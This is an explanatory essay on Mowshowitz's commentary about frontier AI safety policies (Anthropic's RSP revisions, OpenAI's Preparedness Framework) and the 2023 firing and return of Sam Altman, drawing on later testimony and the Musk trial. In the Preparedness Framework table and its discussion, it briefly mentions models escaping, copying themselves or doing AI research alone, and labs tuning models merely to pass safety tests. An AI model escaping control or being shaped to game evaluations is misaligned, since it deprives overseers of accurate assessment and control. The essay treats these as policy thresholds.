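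Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, feared that RSPs would use up the limited attention politicians had for AI. He thought governments might accept a stricter policy than letting companies carry on until tests proved a model dangerous. Campos went further and wanted people to treat the existing RSPs as harmful by default.

Mowshowitz agreed with Christiano that the value of RSPs depended mainly on how they affected regulation. He would welcome even a seriously flawed RSP if it made good laws easier to pass, but he thought RSPs would probably do more harm than good if politicians took them as a substitute for laws. Christiano and Karnofsky both wanted regulation, so the two sides mostly disagreed about how politicians would react, and nobody had much evidence about that in 2023.

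He therefore cared a great deal about what Anthropic said in public. In October, Amodei said on a podcast that an indefinite pause was an "extreme position" that didn't make much sense to him. Mowshowitz thought remarks like this could turn the RSP into an argument against doing more. At Bletchley, Amodei said RSPs were a prototype for regulation, not a replacement for it, which Mowshowitz called a huge step in the right direction.

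### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its own policy on 18 December, a month after its board had fired and reinstated Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) admitted that the scientific study of catastrophic risks from AI had fallen "far short of where we need to be". It rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories. Mowshowitz went through them in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), summarising the top two levels roughly as follows:

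| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finds and exploits valuable flaws in well-defended systems without help, or carries out a detailed plan of attack | Does the same at the highest level, or plans and carries out new attacks given only a goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps an expert invent a new threat, or a student with basic training produce a known one | Helps an expert invent a highly dangerous threat, or anyone produce a known one, or does all the engineering itself |
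| Persuasion | Matches people who change opinion across a whole country | Can persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest |
| Autonomy | Does open-ended research that is a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself at a profit, escapes, or does AI research entirely alone |

OpenAI would rate each model before and after adding precautions, and the model's worst category would decide its overall rating. OpenAI could release a model rated Medium or lower after precautions, and continue developing one rated High or lower. It would run the tests at every doubling of effective compute, twice as often as Anthropic.

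Under OpenAI's plan, a Preparedness team would do the testing, and a safety advisory group would review the results. The company's leadership would then decide, and the board could reverse the decision. Mowshowitz was pleased that the board now had an option besides firing the chief executive. But he wanted all four groups to have a veto over risky decisions, and a "big red button" to stop work in an emergency. He compared the plan to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which engineers could advise against the launch but couldn't prevent it.

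His main objection was that the thresholds were too high. He thought a model that could escape or do AI research alone would already be an emergency by the time anyone confirmed it, so he wanted OpenAI to stop when further training might produce such a model. He wrote "No no no no no!" beside the rule that let OpenAI keep training a Critical model if precautions brought its rating down to High, because the precautions might fail and a model could do harm during training. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, first welcomed the document, but an update a day later warned that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category.

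He found the weapons thresholds "a bit of a mess" and the persuasion ones too vague to test. High and Critical often seemed to him so close that a model might move from one to the other very quickly. He still thought the framework had exceeded expectations and was very happy that it existed. He called both companies' documents promising foundations, provided staff followed their spirit and didn't just tune models to pass the tests. Wasil also found things to praise in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2024), but still believed voluntary commitments would be insufficient.

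### What happened to the policies

OpenAI's revised framework of 2025 kept only the High and Critical levels. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Mowshowitz conceded that Low and Medium had never restricted anything, since everyone agreed that Medium models could be released. He still missed them because they gave people a scale for comparing models below High.

Anthropic revised its policy more often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Mowshowitz's posts on version 3 show how little of the 2023 machinery is left:

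| Version | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Dropped the sixfold buffer and the fixed tests; the autonomy alarm now led to further study instead of ASL-3 precautions |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define each level before reaching the one below |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the fourfold checkpoints and the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do |

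Anthropic made these changes because, by 2024, it had decided that the abilities in its autonomy test didn't call for ASL-3 precautions and that the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise buffer. Mowshowitz had said in 2023 that Anthropic was too confident about buffers, but he had wanted wider ones, and Anthropic instead stopped specifying one.

Anthropic also removed the footnote about rivals, which in version 2 had allowed it to lower its precautions if another company was about to pass a dangerous threshold without taking equivalent precautions, on the grounds that Anthropic's own models would then add little risk. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

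In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises that, if it has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' precautions if all of them can show that theirs are strong. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* (2026), the second of his two posts on the new version, Mowshowitz points out that neither promise covers a close race against a less careful rival, which he considers the most likely case.

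Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", but wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He also argued that companies don't know enough to choose binding rules in advance, and that Anthropic had chosen some badly.

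In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026), Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting the change before it had to break the old rules. He didn't think the company should pause just because it had once said it would. But he insisted that it had broken promises people relied on, and wrote, "The experiment is over." Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Hubinger answered that his 2023 comments described where the lines were and didn't guarantee that they would never move.

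Karnofsky is right that the first version allowed revisions, but the emergency it described was a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, which is very different from ordinary competition. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers version 3, conceded that the original text and many of his colleagues had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. Mowshowitz has the stronger case on the broken promise, but he largely left open whether a pause by Anthropic alone would have made anyone safer. He promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at serious cost.

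He was also worried about the new standard of a "strong argument" for safety, because Anthropic would usually judge its own arguments, and OpenAI or Meta would do the same if they adopted the rule. He conceded that a government could abuse the power to decide. He welcomed a new requirement that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve any decision that relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, but he wanted the same approval for every substantial increase in capability.

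By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, formerly ARC Evals, is the testing organisation that advised Anthropic on the first version of its policy. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put the idea of such policies into law, so RSPs did serve as a prototype for regulation, as Amodei had hoped. But Thomas acknowledged that their central feature, a duty to stop when a model crosses a set threshold, had not made it into regulation.

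## How did he explain the firing and return of Sam Altman?

In November 2023, a nonprofit board of six controlled OpenAI. Three members worked there: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside members fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

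The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her within days with Emmett Shear. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 employees threatened to follow him, according to Reuters (2023), and Sutskever changed sides. Late on 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo.

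### From facts to a theory

Mowshowitz published *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* on 20 November, before Altman returned. He warned against pretending to know more than anyone did, and mostly listed events. But he stated as fact that the board thought Altman was moving too fast and worrying too little about safety. A LessWrong commenter who had seen "basically nothing concrete" asked for proof.

By 22 November Mowshowitz had set out his theory in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*. The board answered to no shareholders, but it could do little except hire or fire the chief executive and choose its own members, so directors who disliked how Altman ran the company could only sack him or put up with him. Mowshowitz argued that sacking him was dangerous because Altman had spent years hiring people loyal to him.

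Altman could rely on two of the six seats, his own and Brockman's. In October, Toner and two colleagues had published *Decoding Intentions*, an academic paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic in its efforts to show it took safety seriously. The New York Times reported that Altman reprimanded her. He told colleagues in an email that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Senior leaders, including Sutskever, then discussed whether to remove her.

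Mowshowitz thought the paper was trivial. He inferred that Altman was using it as a pretext to remove Toner, because without her Altman could have filled the board with allies. Mowshowitz called the move against her "a smoking gun". In his reading, the other directors had to act before Altman gained control of the board, and Sutskever's support gave them the votes.

Mowshowitz could only guess why the board then said so little. He thought it probably had many small reasons to distrust Altman but no single damning one, and that people tend to judge a list of ten examples by the weakest. Giving details might also have caused legal trouble or made a settlement harder. He still thought the board had "utterly failed" to communicate, and that its silence had let Altman's side tell the story.

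Mowshowitz wrote that he didn't know what had motivated the board, but he also put "Altman Started it" in a heading. One commenter complained that the post was useful speculation that "reads as a reporting of facts". The complaint was fair, because Mowshowitz's theory depended on the reprimand and the talk of removing Toner having caused the firing. The Times had reported both, but not that they caused it.

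### The objections

One reader asked why the board's four-to-two majority had to either fire Altman immediately or let him win. The reader suggested that the four could have removed him from the board but kept him as chief executive, appointed more directors who agreed with them, or publicly backed Toner. Others replied that the four were not a reliable majority, since Sutskever abandoned them within days, and that a chief executive who had failed to remove one director would try again. They also argued that filling the empty seats would itself have shown a lack of confidence in Altman, who might have retaliated.

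These replies explain why the board wanted Altman gone, but not why it had to fire him that week. The four directors who fired him also removed Brockman from the board that day, so they had the votes to change the board first. Replacing the three directors who had left earlier that year would have protected Toner and made the majority less dependent on Sutskever. Altman might have fought that too, but his complaint would have been much less sympathetic than being fired without explanation.

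Another reader thought the four directors should have called a full board meeting, told Altman they wanted him out, and asked him why they shouldn't go ahead. The reader suspected they were afraid he might change one of their minds, and asked whether people that unsure should make such a decision at all. Someone replied that Altman would have arrived with the support of the staff and Microsoft, and that Sutskever would have backed down. That is plausible, given how quickly Sutskever backed down later, but it is also a reason to doubt that the board was ready to fire anyone.

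Some readers defended the reprimand. One argued that directors should raise criticism privately and resign before airing it in public. A commenter from Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, replied that Mowshowitz sat on the board of Lightcone's fiscal sponsor and that it would be crazy to punish him for public criticism. The dispute over etiquette mattered less once reporters began to describe how Altman had tried to remove Toner.

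### The rival explanations

Many people thought the dispute was about safety. Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, wrote that The Atlantic's reporting strongly supported this theory, with one side wanting to get products to market and the other wanting slower, safer progress. But when Toner resigned on 29 November, she said the issue was whether the board could supervise the company, and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Shear said he had checked before taking the job and that the board hadn't acted over any "specific disagreement on safety", though LessWrong readers were suspicious of the word "specific".

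Reuters reported a more dramatic explanation from two sources, who said several researchers had written to the board about a discovery, reportedly called Q*, that they believed could threaten humanity. Mowshowitz left it out of his late November post, *OpenAI: Altman Returns* (2023), because he didn't believe it had "played a substantive role". Sutskever later testified about complaints over Altman's conduct, which supports Mowshowitz's view.

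Mowshowitz was less perceptive about a third explanation, complaints from senior staff, which turned out to be much more important than he thought. In December, The Washington Post reported that a few of OpenAI's leaders had gone to the board that autumn and described Altman as psychologically abusive. In *OpenAI: Leaks Confirm the Story* (2023), Mowshowitz found it concerning that they had gone to the board at all, but he thought the details sounded like ordinary company life and that the complaints had helped justify the firing "on the margin".

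### The first leaks

*Leaks Confirm the Story* also covered new articles in The New York Times, Time and Business Insider. Mowshowitz thought they confirmed his theory and showed a clear case of Altman saying something untrue. When the board fired Altman, it asked him to support an interim chief executive. He agreed, but within hours he was fighting to return. A commenter pointed out that Altman had promised to support the interim chief, not the board, and seemed to stay on good terms with both Murati and Shear. The Times wrote that Altman had changed his mind, which is different from lying.

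The articles also reported a more serious charge from people familiar with the board's discussions, who said Altman had falsely told directors that another director wanted Toner out. Altman denied misleading anyone but admitted that his attempt to remove her had been "ham-fisted". Mowshowitz wrote that if Altman had said this, the board needed to fire him and should have told everyone why.

He also noticed a problem with his own account, writing "I don't get it". If Sutskever had favoured removing Altman for a month or more, the board had enough time to prepare, which made its rush even harder to explain.

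Business Insider reported that OpenAI's employees had badly wanted to avoid working for Microsoft. Mowshowitz guessed that many would have gone if Altman had stayed there, but that plenty would have chosen something else. The employees' letter had said only that they might leave. Mowshowitz had argued in *Altman Returns* that OpenAI would have been fine if everyone had accepted the firing, citing Altman's statement that its leaders were ready to run it without him. A subscriber replied that nobody else could raise money as well as Altman, and rightly added that his compliment proved very little, since bosses say such things to be nice.

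### The outside review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI: The Board Expands* (2024). The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. They attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons.

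The lawyers concluded that the board was entitled to fire Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They noted that the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond. This supported the view of readers who had wanted a full meeting. Altman apologised for how he had treated one former director and said he could have handled it "with more grace and care".

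Mowshowitz headed his discussion "The Investigation Probably Was Not Real". His best evidence came from a witness who told The Washington Post that WilmerHale had offered no way to share information confidentially. People who accuse their chief executive of retaliating against critics are unlikely to speak freely without confidentiality. In November he had worried that Taylor's description of the planned review was weak and that the public might never get a true explanation. The findings could still be right, though, and those on safety matched what Toner had said.

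Fortune (2024) reported that Toner gave her first long public account of the affair in May 2024 and accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. She and McCauley also wrote about it in The Economist. Taylor and Summers replied there that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI, and pointed to the review.

### What reporters and witnesses added

In 2025, The Wall Street Journal published a detailed reconstruction by Keach Hagey. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #12* (2025) that it settled most of the remaining questions and confirmed his story. Among the incidents he took from it were these:

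- Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should go. McCauley had said no such thing.
- He said that OpenAI's joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner found that it had approved one.
- He told Murati that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review. The head lawyer denied saying so.
- He didn't tell the board about ChatGPT before its release, or that he personally owned OpenAI's investment fund. He said the ownership was temporary and for tax reasons.

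Mowshowitz concluded that either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members were lying. But the directors could also have honestly misunderstood some of what Altman said, or been right about it and still had milder options than firing him. Mowshowitz also pasted the article into Claude, which answered that the firing was justified. A reader remarked that Claude would probably answer yes to a question phrased like his, whatever the article contained.

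Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company, accusing it and Altman of abandoning its charitable mission. In a sworn deposition for the case, Sutskever confirmed that he had accused Altman in a 52-page memo of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Mowshowitz quoted the testimony in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* (2025). Some of the evidence was second-hand. Sutskever said Murati had told him that Altman set her against another executive, Daniela Amodei.

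Sutskever also said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it hadn't been feasible while most of the board was friendly to Altman. That is hard to reconcile with "Altman Started it". Sutskever wanted Altman out long before Toner's paper appeared, so Altman's attempt to remove her can't have started the dispute, though it may have determined when the board fired him. Mowshowitz was right that control of the board mattered and that Altman had tried to push Toner out, but he had missed how much of the case against Altman came from Murati and Sutskever.

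Mowshowitz wrote in the same post that the firing was mostly about ordinary business issues and not safety, "as I said at the time". In 2023, however, he had described outside directors who wanted a more cautious OpenAI, and his list of possible grievances included price cuts that fed the AI boom and reported lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act. Neither is among the incidents he later took from Hagey. But two of the alleged lies in Hagey's account concerned safety reviews, so dishonesty and safety are harder to separate than he suggested in 2025.

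McCauley's testimony at the trial in 2026 blurred that distinction further. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her saying that the directors had increasingly doubted whether they were really overseeing the company just as the stakes for AI safety were rising. A board worried about existential risk has an extra reason to care whether the chief executive tells it the truth, even if no particular safety decision is in dispute.

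Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told Altman that four witnesses (Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley) had testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he wasn't aware of their testimony but did not agree with it. He called himself honest and trustworthy, regretted the "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

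He also testified that he returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* adds that Molo pressed him about his conditions for returning, which included getting rid of the old board. In December 2023, Mowshowitz said he could believe either that the board had asked Altman to come back or that Altman had reacted with defiance, but not both.

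The jury did not decide who was telling the truth, because on 18 May 2026, after about two hours, it found that Musk had sued too late, as Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026) explains. The evidence that Altman misled colleagues is strong, because four people who worked closely with him say he did, and three of them clearly held this view in 2023. It is harder to prove that he meant to deceive them. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, defended him in 2025 as "no more flawed than anyone". Mowshowitz disagreed, but said he still considered Altman better than a generic replacement.

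By 2026, Mowshowitz had little patience with Altman's explanations. In *OpenAI #16* (2026), he quoted an account of a confrontation in which Altman denied that a contract with Microsoft contained a certain clause, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, read the clause aloud to him. The account said that Altman didn't remember this, which Mowshowitz corrected to say that Altman claimed not to remember it.

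### Was it "far from over"?

Mowshowitz ended *The Battle of the Board* by predicting that the fight was "far from over", provided the new directors took OpenAI's charter seriously. He had some grounds for hope. Altman's side had first demanded that every director resign. By holding out, the old board kept D'Angelo, won a say in choosing new members, and secured the promise of an investigation, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*. In December, Mowshowitz was "bullish" on the new board.

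Less than four months after the prediction, he opened *The Board Expands* with "It is largely over." Altman had regained his board seat, and three new directors had joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony; and Fidji Simo of the delivery company Instacart. Mowshowitz found no close ties between them and Altman, but also no expertise in AI and no stated views on existential risk. He thought they would probably let Altman do as he liked unless trouble arose. The board's new veto under the Preparedness Framework would matter only if the directors were willing to overrule Altman.

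In 2025, Mowshowitz judged that Altman effectively controlled OpenAI and that most of its strongest alignment researchers had left. He also changed his mind about how Altman had won. In 2023, he had admired Altman's campaign as masterful and thought both sides were willing to destroy the company. In *OpenAI #12*, he wrote that only Altman had been willing to do so, and that Altman won because his opponents handled the conflict badly. The board once had nine members, five of them loyal to Altman without counting Sutskever. Altman let three of those allies leave without replacing them, losing the majority that had protected him.

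OpenAI completed its conversion to a for-profit company in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk asked the court to undo the conversion and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. Altman's position was therefore still in dispute two and a half years after the firing, though the challenge now came from a rival company's owner rather than OpenAI's board. After the jury ruled against Musk, his lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).
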